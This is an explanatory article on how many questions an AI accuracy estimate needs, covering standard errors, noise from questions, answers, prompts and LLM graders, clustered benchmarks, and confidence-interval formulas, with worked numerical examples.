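# How many questions an accuracy estimate needs: sampling noise, confidence intervals and the plots that show when a score has settled

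## What an accuracy score from a limited set of questions estimates

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a system answers correctly. Developers report it for almost every kind of AI system, using tests that range from a few dozen hand-written questions to published benchmarks of many thousands. The questions in a test form the evaluation set, which many papers call a test set or held-out set because the system must not have trained on it. A question can be any item scored as right or wrong, including a programming task where the code has to pass its tests.

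Suppose a system answers 40 of 50 questions correctly, an accuracy of 80%. If the evaluator had picked 50 other, equally suitable questions, the same system might have scored 76% or 86%. The 80% is an estimate of the system's true accuracy, its expected score over all the questions the evaluator cares about. A short formula gives the typical distance between the estimate and the true accuracy, which depends mostly on the number of questions.

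### Each question as a trial

The usual model treats each question as an independent trial, like the toss of a biased coin, with probability p of a correct answer, where p is the system's true accuracy. The model works even if some questions are easy for the system and others hopeless, as long as the evaluator draws them at random. If a system always solves 80% of the questions in a huge pool and always fails the rest, each randomly drawn question has an 80% chance of a correct answer. The independence assumption fails more easily, for example when ten questions are about the same text passage and the system tends to get them right or wrong together.

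Record a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that the average is p. A correct answer lies 1−p above the average and occurs with probability p; a wrong answer lies p below it and occurs with probability 1−p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is then p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², and this simplifies to p(1−p). Variances of independent outcomes add up, so the number of correct answers among n questions has variance np(1−p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, and dividing by n shrinks the variance by n², to p(1−p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error:

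standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

The standard error is the standard deviation of the accuracy over imagined repetitions of the evaluation, each with a fresh set of n questions. The true accuracy p is unknown, so we use the observed accuracy to estimate the standard error. For 40 correct answers out of 50, the result is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with each score, which lets readers check the calculation.

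The accuracy itself has a fairly mild effect on the standard error. With 50 questions, the standard error is 7.1 points at a true accuracy of 50%, where it is largest, and 3.1 points at 95%. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions halve it and a hundred times as many divide it by ten. At 80% accuracy, it is 2.8 points with 200 questions and 1.4 with 800. The same rule applies to *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a set of maths problems built from 100 templates. One model's accuracy in one language has a standard error of 2.29 points on that set, and halving it would take roughly 400 templates.

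### Small random sets are noisy without being flattering

If a system whose true accuracy is exactly 80% answers ten further sets of 50 random questions, it might get 41, 37, 43, 40, 38, 45, 39, 34, 42 and 40 correct. These scores range from 68% to 90%, although the system hasn't changed. The binomial distribution gives the exact chances under the coin model. About 95% of such sets will have between 35 and 45 correct answers, and only one in seven will have exactly 40.

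The ten scores average 79.8%. The average over many random sets settles on the true accuracy, whatever the size of the sets, so statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. A small set of random questions therefore does not inflate a system's score on average. In this example, 44% of sets give a score above 80% and 42% give one below. Runestone Academy's *Investigation 1.13*, a statistics textbook chapter, explains that bias depends on how one samples and that a larger sample only reduces the spread.

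A score can also be too high for other reasons. A developer who runs all ten sets and publishes only the best result reports 90%. Scoring a system on its own training data also inflates the score, because the system's makers fitted it to those answers. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains that the error on training data is in general a biased estimate of the true error, whereas scoring a fixed classifier on fresh data is plain estimation of a mean. Reusing held-out questions can inflate the score less obviously. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, attributes the validity of a held-out score to the system's independence from the held-out data. Developers who repeatedly tune a system against the same questions weaken that independence, and the score drifts upward even though nobody trained on the questions directly.

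### A fixed benchmark or a population of questions

"All the questions that the evaluator cares about" can mean two quite different things, and the right standard error depends on which.

Sometimes only the questions at hand matter. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, define a model's accuracy as its average result over one fixed bank of questions and nothing beyond it. Their reason is that curated test collections often include adversarial and edge cases, so they need not represent what users ask. An evaluator who takes this view and scores the whole bank has no question noise left, that is, no variation from which questions came up. A repeat would use the same problems, as Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, points out, so differences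 in difficulty between them are not sampling noise. (A system that answers the same question differently on different days adds noise of its own.)

More often, the questions stand for many others that somebody could have asked. Miller bases the standard error on the assumption that the benchmark is a random sample from an unseen, infinite population of questions. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, explicitly treats its 1,000 tasks as draws from a larger hypothetical population. Under this assumption, scoring every question in the benchmark removes none of the noise from the choice of questions, because the whole benchmark is the sample.

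Suppose the system in the running example always solves 40 of the 50 questions and always fails the other 10. It will score 80% on every rerun, which is its exact accuracy on those 50 questions. The score still has a standard error of 5.7 points as an estimate of the system's accuracy on questions of that kind.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the score on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and the score over the wider population "generalized accuracy". NIST, the US standards institute, says in *New Report*, its own summary of that work, that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

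Treating repeated runs as independent questions can give a confidence interval that is too narrow for new problems and too wide for the fixed set. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts. Treating the 495 runs of one model on one prompt as 495 independent questions gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, because five runs on one problem usually had the same result. On average, models passed all five or failed all five on 80% of the problems. For the fixed set of 99, the same interval was about twice as wide as it should have been, because it counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as noise.

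The right target depends on the claim. Ye treats the fixed benchmark as the target for reports of performance on a published test and for comparisons of two models on the same problems. A claim that a system is "good at programming" is about a population of problems, even if its author doesn't say so. Hardly anyone draws benchmark questions at random from a population, which is a weakness of the population view. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used the most recent public problems from one website, and they concede that treating these as a random sample is an idealisation. The standard error measures variation from random sampling and leaves out any systematic difference between the benchmark and the questions that users bring.

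There is also a middle case, common when a full run costs too much: the fixed benchmark is the target, but the evaluator scores only a random subset of it. Each question that the evaluator scores is one less to be uncertain about. For a subset of n questions from a benchmark of N, drawn without repeats, one multiplies the standard error by a correction factor:

√((N−n)/(N−1))

The factor is close to 1 for a small subset and reaches 0 when n equals N. For a benchmark of 500 questions and an accuracy of 80%, with one settled outcome per question, the standard errors in percentage points are:

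| Questions scored | Target: the population behind the benchmark | Target: these 500 questions only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 125 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 250 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 450 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 0 |

Runestone Academy's rule of thumb is to ignore the finite population correction when the benchmark has more than 20 times as many questions as the subset, because the correction then lowers the standard error by at most about 2.5%. The share of the benchmark covered therefore has little effect on the noise until it gets large. For example, a score on 50 random questions from a benchmark of 10,000 is practically as noisy as a score on 50 from a benchmark of a million.

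Measured spreads in scores agree with the corrected formula. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 40 tasks at random from public results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The corrected formula gives 7.6 points for a system with a true accuracy of 50% and 7.0 for one with 70%. The correction was too large to ignore when Qiu drew 100 maths problems, each from a different one of 250 templates. The ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points, but the measured spread was 2.65. The correction factor of √(150/249), or 0.78, accounts for nearly all of the difference.

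### What a 95% confidence interval means

A confidence interval is a range around the score, calculated from the standard error. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For 40 correct answers out of 50, that gives about 69% to 91%. Other formulas are more accurate for small question sets and for scores near 0% or 100%.

The 95% describes how often the procedure works. If many evaluators each drew a fresh set of questions and computed an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. The share that actually contain it is called the coverage. In the ten sets above, where the true accuracy is 80%, nine intervals contain it. The exception is the interval for the set with 45 correct answers, which runs from 82% to 98%. An evaluator who had only that set would see nothing in the data to suggest that the interval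 missed the true accuracy.

An interval's coverage can differ from the stated 95%. With 50 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the simple formula gives 93.8% coverage. In Qiu's draws of 100 maths problems, the interval without the correction for a limited pool contained the target 99% of the time and was wider than necessary.

Before the evaluation, the 95% confidence interval it will produce has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy. Afterwards, the particular interval from 69% to 91% either contains the true accuracy or doesn't. Assigning a probability to that requires a further assumption, a prior distribution that states how plausible each accuracy was before anyone saw the data. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* uses the term "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for concluding from the confidence level that the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying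 in this interval. The mistake is widespread, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports such misreadings even among people with long experience and substantial education.

When an evaluation is rerun with fresh questions, the second score has about an 83% chance of falling inside the first score's 95% interval, not the 95% chance that the interval is sometimes misread to mean. The second score has its own sampling error, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large as that of either score. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors of a single score to each side, which is only about 1.39 standard errors of the difference. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives the same 83% figure for the ideal case. About one repeat in six will therefore fall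 outside the interval even though nothing has gone wrong.

An interval has its stated coverage only if all the assumptions behind it hold. Errors in the answer key and questions that leaked into the training data shift the score, and the interval doesn't account for either. Adding more questions with the same fault narrows the interval around the wrong value.

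## Find out which sources of variation are present

The formula √(p(1−p)/n) is right when a system answers each of n independent questions once and the marking has no errors. It gives the total noise in a score but not the sources of that noise, which an evaluator needs to know to reduce it. For example, asking every question five times helps a lot if the system is erratic, but not at all if it gives the same answers each time. Many evaluations also break the formula's assumptions, because the questions come in groups, the score depends on the wording of the prompt, or another language model makes some marking errors.

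### Question noise and answer noise

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same system can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Each question therefore has its own success rate x, the share of answers that would be correct if the system answered it many times. A score varies by chance both because another sample of questions would have different success rates and because each answer is correct with probability x.

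By the law of total variance, a standard result in probability, the variance of a single outcome is the sum of two parts:

Var(outcome) = Var(x) + E[s²]

Var(x) is the variance of the success rates across questions, and it produces the question noise. The variance of one answer to a given question is s², which equals x(1−x) by the earlier coin argument. E[s²] is the average of s² over all questions, and it produces the answer noise.

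With right-or-wrong scoring and one answer per question, the total variance depends only on the accuracy p, however it splits between questions and answers. The questions' success rates x have mean p, so Var(x) = E[x²] − p². The answer variance averages E[x] − E[x²], or p − E[x²]. The two add up to p − p², which equals p(1−p).

If the system answers each question K times and the evaluator averages the results, the answer variance shrinks by a factor of K. Averaging over n independent questions then divides everything by n:

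Var(accuracy) = (Var(x) + E[s²]/K) / n

More questions shrink both parts, while more answers per question shrink only the answer noise.

Take two systems with a true accuracy of 80%, each tested on 50 questions. One is perfectly steady, like the system that always solved the same 40 of 50 questions. Its success rates are all 0 or 1, so Var(x) is 0.16 and E[s²] is zero. The other is erratic, with an 80% chance on every question, so Var(x) is zero and E[s²] is 0.16. Both scores have a standard error of 5.7 points with one answer per question. With ten answers per question, the erratic system's standard error drops to 1.8 points and the steady system's stays at 5.7. (A model that guesses blindly among four options is a real example of the erratic kind, because its success rate is 25% on every question.)

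Most systems lie somewhere in between. Miller works through a case where the success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average of x is then 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, which makes Var(x) = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and E[s²] = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Answer noise makes up two thirds of the total of 1/4. Repeated answers have this effect:

| Answers per question | Variance per question | Reduction in variance | Standard error with 100 questions (points) |
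|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | – | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 33% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1/9 | 56% | 3.3 |
| unlimited | 1/12 | 67% | 2.9 |

The second answer removes a third of the variance, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by a smaller proportion, at most 42% here.

With repeated answers, each question's score is the average of its K outcomes, and the standard error is the standard deviation of these n averages divided by √n. Pooling all n × K answers as if they were separate questions gives the wrong result, as the programming runs of Zhou and colleagues showed.

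An evaluator can remove answer noise completely if the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token (a word or piece of a word) and the evaluator can see the probability that the model assigns to each token. The probability of the correct option is then x itself. Miller recommends scoring with these probabilities where they are available. The method doesn't work if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the probability of the final token then depends on that reasoning.

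### What the spread between runs leaves out

A common way to measure noise is to run the whole evaluation several times and see how much the score varies. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) did this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models, each in two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and at two settings for randomness. They ran each of the twelve configurations on all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

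The gap between a configuration's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 23.9%, but single runs scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. Someone who ran this agent once before and once after a change that did nothing could easily have reported a 3-point improvement. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

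These figures contain only answer noise. Every run used the same 500 tasks, so however many runs one adds, they can't show what would have happened with 500 different tasks. The total is easy to calculate, though, and subtraction then gives the missing part. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for programming, averaged 34.4% in R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The total standard error of one run is √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. Variances add up, so the question noise is √(2.1² − 1.5²), about 1.5 points. The same calculation for three other configurations gives:

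| Agent | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Total standard error of one run | Question noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The last column is rough because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. Still, question noise is at least comparable to answer noise in all four rows and clearly larger in the two nano-agent rows.

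Omitting the variation between tasks matters more when an evaluator averages several runs. The mean of ten runs of DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym has a standard error of 1.5/√10, or about 0.5 points, as an estimate of the agent's accuracy on these 500 tasks. As an estimate of its accuracy on programming tasks of this kind, the same mean has a standard error of 1.6 points, more than three times as much. Bjarnason and colleagues advise about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement. That advice is based only on the variation between runs, so it applies only to claims about those 500 tasks.

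Chance affected the results on some tasks more than others. With five attempts per task, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on more than a third of the tasks. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 76.2% and 49.1%, so about a quarter had mixed results.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimated both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. Answer noise was usually the larger part of the noise in the difference between two models on the same questions. This can't be assumed to hold for a single model's score, because a comparison cancels much of the difficulty that both models share, which remains in a single score.

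Another of Wang's findings does help with single scores. The Beta(p, 1−p) distribution fitted questions' success rates well. It puts many questions near 0 or 1 and fewer in the middle, and it implies that Var(x) and E[s²] both equal p(1−p)/2. An even split is therefore a sensible first guess when only the accuracy is known, and the two R2E-Gym agents come close to it. Wang also found that better models' success rates cluster closer to 0 and 1, which makes question noise a larger share of the total.

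### Why temperature zero is no cure

Evaluators often try to remove answer noise by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. The scores then look more stable, but the total noise may not fall.

Miller shows this with true-or-false questions whose success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 at the normal temperature. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its success rate was above 50% and always wrong if it was below. The answer variance of 1/6 disappears, but Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures. Averaging repeated answers can remove up to two thirds of that variance at the normal temperature, but none of it at temperature zero.

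Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a benchmark for reasoning about code, followed the same pattern. Question noise was larger than answer noise at a temperature of 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, but total noise was similar at both temperatures.

Temperature zero can also change the accuracy. If the success rates in Miller's example spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average is 67% at the normal temperature. Three quarters of the questions have a success rate above 50%, so the score at temperature zero is 75%. Accuracy can also fall, as it did for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, which solved 31.4% of the programming tasks at a temperature of 1 and only 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who chose temperature zero to get a stable score would have measured a much weaker agent than the one people use.

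The number also wouldn't have been stable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at the models' usual settings, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. For example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a web framework. They differed at the 94th, after which one run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

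Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. The right temperature is the one people will use the system at, which may be zero.

### Questions that come in clusters

Many benchmarks contain clusters of related questions, such as several about one text passage, one problem in ten languages, or many variants of one template. Outcomes within a cluster tend to be correlated, so a second question about a passage adds less information than a question about a new one.

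The clustered standard error corrects for this. Write s for the outcome of a question and s̄ for the overall accuracy:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j from the same cluster. A product is positive if both outcomes lie on the same side of the average, and negative if they lie on opposite sides. If outcomes within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If they always agree, the result is the standard error from counting each cluster as one question.

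For clusters of equal size, the correction takes a simple form. Let each cluster have m questions, and let r be the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster. Each question then has m−1 partners, and each partner contributes r times the variance of an outcome. The variance of the accuracy grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m−1)r

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. Suppose a reading test has 100 passages with five questions each, and r is 0.4. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so the 500 questions are as informative as about 192 independent ones. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.9 points, compared with 1.8 from the ordinary formula.

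Writing more questions about the same passages helps very little. With ten per passage, the test's 1,000 questions would give an estimate only as precise as one from 217 independent questions. Even with unlimited questions per passage, the 100 passages could never give more precision than 100/0.4 = 250 independent questions.

Miller measured the effect for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM consists of 250 maths problems in ten languages each. The last two columns of the table follow from the measured ratios, and treat all clusters in a benchmark as equally large:

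| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered / ordinary standard error | Worth about this many independent questions | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 | 0.1 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. Both ask several questions about each passage, so one can't tell from the format alone how strong the clustering is and has to calculate it from the results. The clustered formula needs a fair number of clusters and can be badly off with only five or ten passages.

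Clusters add no noise if the target is a fixed benchmark and the evaluator scores all of it.

Questions made from the same template form a cluster. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* uses a program to fill each of 100 templates with 20 different sets of names and numbers, which makes 2,000 questions per language. Differences between templates account for 93% of the variance in a model's score. Going from 5 variants per template to 10 lowers the standard error by 6%, going from 10 to 20 lowers it by another 3%, and unlimited variants would lower it by at most 3.4% more. The 2,000 questions are about as informative as 213 separate problems from the original benchmark, asked once each. Generating more variants takes almost no work and helps against memorised answers, but making the score much more precise requires new templates.

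The ranking of the models settled with far fewer templates than their accuracies did. With ten templates, a model's accuracy had a standard error of 7.3 points, but the order of the models had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the order on all 100 templates, where 1 would mean an identical order. With 50 templates, the correlation was 0.99. This is probably because all models face the same templates, so a draw of unusually hard ones lowers every model's score.

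The high correlations need some caution, though, because the models ranged from very small to about 70 billion parameters, and it doesn't take many questions to rank models that different. Two models of similar strength can still swap places. The subset rankings were also compared with the ranking on the full set, which includes the subset's templates, so the correlation must reach 1 at 100 templates however noisy the full ranking is.

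### Prompt wording

The same question can take many forms, with a different instruction, a different layout of the options or a typing error. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of eight popular benchmarks without changing the correct answers. For most of the openly available models it tested, roughly half of the variance in outcomes came from the model answering the same question correctly in one form and incorrectly in another. A single kind of alteration changed the order of six models in 63% of cases. The experiment used one answer per form, so these numbers include ordinary answer noise and are an upper limit on the effect of wording. Many of the alterations were also errors, such as typos and merged words, that a careful evaluator wouldn't introduce.

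Ordinary rewordings of a prompt can have a small effect on accuracy. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four versions of the prompt for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%.

Even a small effect of this kind can make an interval much too narrow, because adding questions doesn't reduce the effect. A wording that suits a model better overall raises its score by the same amount on 500 questions as on 10,000. Suppose accuracy varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the true accuracy is 80%. With 500 questions, the ordinary standard error is 1.8 points, but it rises to 2.0 when the variation between wordings is included, so a 95% interval based on the ordinary figure covers the true accuracy only 91% of the time. With 10,000 questions,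 the two standard errors are 0.4 and 1.1 points, and coverage drops to 53%. Messing also found in simulations that the usual interval missed more often as the evaluation got larger.

Averaging over several wordings reduces this noise. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) treats the wording as a random draw and gives a method for choosing how many to use. The evaluator runs a cheap model with about 100 wordings, then finds the smallest number for which the average over a random selection of that size has at least a 90% chance of being within 1 point of the average over all of them. This number differed between models and benchmarks, so there is no general figure. Averaging is unnecessary if the claim is about one particular prompt, such as the one built into a product.

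### Errors by the grader

When answers are free text, a second language model often decides which are correct. Its mistakes shift the score, and adding more questions does not average out that shift.

Let a be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judged accuracy is then, on average:

judged accuracy = accuracy × (1−b) + (1−accuracy) × a

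*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers (a = 0.3) and rejects 10% of correct ones (b = 0.1). If a system's true accuracy is 50%, then out of every 100 answers this grader accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 15 of the 50 wrong ones, for a measured accuracy of 60%. A system with a true accuracy of 20% scores 42%, and one with 90% scores 84%. The two errors cancel out only at a true accuracy of 75%, so systems below that score too high and systems above it score too low. All differences between systems shrink to 60% of their true size.

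Solving the equation for the accuracy gives a correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and have long used for imperfect medical tests:

accuracy = (judged accuracy − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the system with a judged accuracy of 60%, this gives (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 50%, as it should.

Nobody knows a and b exactly. The evaluator has to estimate them from answers that people have also marked, and that adds noise of its own. If m₀ of the hand-marked answers are wrong and m₁ are correct, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected accuracy A, with J for the judged accuracy, as:

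Var(A) = [ J(1−J)/n + (1−A)² × a(1−a)/m₀ + A² × b(1−b)/m₁ ] / (1−a−b)²

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 200 hand-marked answers, half of them wrong. The uncorrected score of 60% seems to have a standard error of 1.5 points, but its 95% interval of 57% to 63% misses the true score of 50%. The corrected score has a standard error of 5.2 points. Even with unlimited test questions, this would only fall to 4.6 points, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the hand-marked answers. Marking more answers by hand would therefore help far more than adding questions.

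The correction becomes unreliable when the grader is poor. The divisor 1−a−b is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts wrong answers as readily as correct ones, and dividing by a number near 0 magnifies every error. The divisor also depends on which system's answers are being graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. When Mistral Large was the grader, the divisor was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies errors by more than ten. Using error rates measured on one system to correct another's score can reverse a comparison. In one of Fiedler's cases, the corrected result favored the weaker model with high confidence.

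The choice of grader also adds variation. Messing had three language models judge 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in how strict the judges were overall made up 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular responses made up another 16.7%. Averaging the verdicts of several judges reduces this variation, but it doesn't remove mistakes that all the judges share, which only a comparison with human marking can reveal.

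### Estimate each part from a pilot

A small trial run can show which of these sources matter before the evaluator runs a full evaluation. For question noise and answer noise, 100 questions with five answers each are enough. Saving the outcome of every answer is important because the scores of whole runs give a much less precise estimate of answer noise. When Wang simulated 100 questions with five coin-toss answers each, the estimate from the five run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions.

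Suppose the pilot gives these results, with 400 of the 500 answers correct:

| Correct answers out of 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 64 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The first step is to estimate the answer variance. For a question with an observed success rate of x̂ from K answers, the estimate is x̂(1−x̂) × K/(K−1), where K/(K−1) corrects for the small number of answers. With five answers per question, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.20 if four are correct, 0.30 if three are correct, and 0 if all or none are correct. The average over all 100 questions is 0.066, which estimates E[s²].

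The next step is to calculate the variance of the 100 observed success rates around their average of 0.8, which is 0.107. This overestimates Var(x) because each rate is based on only five answers and still contains some answer noise. That noise adds E[s²]/K, or 0.066/5 = 0.013, and subtracting it leaves 0.094. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the estimate of Var(x) is zero. Var(x) and E[s²] add up to 0.16, which is 0.8 × 0.2, as they must.

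When Wang compared models on 500 maths problems with five answers each, skipping the subtraction made the estimated question variance wrong by about 70%, and using more questions didn't help.

In this example, questions account for 59% of the variance and answers for 41%. The evaluator can put both parts into the formula for any planned evaluation. With 500 questions, the standard error will be about 1.8 points with one answer per question and 1.5 with five. Sampling more answers per question can't reduce it below 1.4.

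If the questions come in clusters, the pilot should include whole clusters, as Miller recommends, because single questions from many passages can't show how strongly outcomes within a passage agree. The design effect is the squared ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one. Subtracting 1 from it and dividing by m−1 gives r, which can be used to calculate the design effect for clusters of a different size.

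An evaluator can test the effect of wording by running the same questions with several reasonable prompts and comparing the accuracies. The overall difficulty of the questions cancels out in this comparison, but answer noise doesn't. In the pilot above, answer noise gives each accuracy a standard error of √(0.066/500), or 1.1 points, so differences of that size between prompts aren't evidence that wording matters. The evaluator should subtract the answer noise variance, 0.066/500, from the variance between the prompts' accuracies, just as with the success rates. Even then, four prompts give only a rough estimate of the variance due to wording.

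When several sources vary at once, it is easier to fit a single statistical model with a separate variance for each. Messing does this for questions, prompts, judges and their combinations, then divides each variance by the number of questions, prompts or judges in the planned evaluation. Keller and colleagues use models from the same family, which also estimate each question's difficulty. In Messing's applications, one or two sources usually accounted for most of the variance, most often the choice of judge.

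If a model does the grading, people should mark a random sample of each system's pilot answers by hand to estimate a and b for that system. Fiedler suggests calculating 1−a−b with a confidence interval for every system before using the correction. If the value is near zero, a better grader is needed. If it clearly differs between two systems, each needs its own error rates.

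## Put an interval around one accuracy score

For 40 correct answers out of 50, the simplest formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 91%. This formula works well for large evaluations with scores far from 0 and 100%, but it can fail badly for small evaluations and extreme scores. For example, a system that answers 20 of 20 questions correctly gets an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 questions can't prove that it never makes mistakes. Other formulas avoid this problem and take little extra work.

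Below, x is the number of correct answers, n is the number of questions, p̂ is the observed accuracy x/n, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The first formulas assume that the questions are independent and that each has one answer, scored right or wrong.

### How the formulas work

The simplest formula is the normal-approximation interval, also called the Wald interval:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n)

It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a normal distribution. A normal distribution has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. The formula computes the standard error from the observed accuracy, so a lucky score also makes the interval too short. The earlier interval for 45 correct answers out of 50 missed the true accuracy of 80% because the formula gave a standard error of 4.2 points instead of 5.7.

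Error bars in published charts are often shorter still. Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies mostly draw bars of one standard error to each side, often without a label. For a score of 40 out of 50, such a bar runs from 74% to 86%. One-standard-error bars contain the true accuracy only about 68% of the time.

The Wilson interval fixes the weak point. It contains every accuracy p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error comes from p itself:

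|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1−p)/n)

For example, a true accuracy of 67% would give a standard error of 6.65 points. The observed 80% is 13 points away, or 1.95 standard errors, so 67% is just inside the interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

( p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√( p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 40 correct answers out of 50, this gives an interval of 67.0% to 88.8%. The interval extends further below 80% than above it because accuracies near 67% have larger standard errors than those near 89%. Intervals calculated this way never go below 0% or above 100%.

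Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, found a shortcut that gives almost the same result. One adds two correct and two wrong answers to the data and then uses the Wald formula. With 42 correct out of 54, the interval is 66.7% to 88.9%. (The exact number to add on each side is z²/2, which is 1.92 for a 95% interval.)

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its lower end is the accuracy at which there would be a 2.5% chance of at least as many correct answers as observed, and its upper end is the accuracy at which there would be a 2.5% chance of at most that many. For 40 correct answers out of 50, the interval runs from 66.3% to 90.0%. The interval covers the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is. Coverage is usually higher than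 95%, because the number of correct answers must be a whole number, so coverage can rarely be exactly 95%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over the true accuracy. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, the distribution after x correct answers to n questions is Beta(x+1, n−x+1), and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The Jeffreys prior puts somewhat more weight near 0 and 100% and gives Beta(x+½, n−x+½). Unlike a confidence interval, the Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, given the prior.

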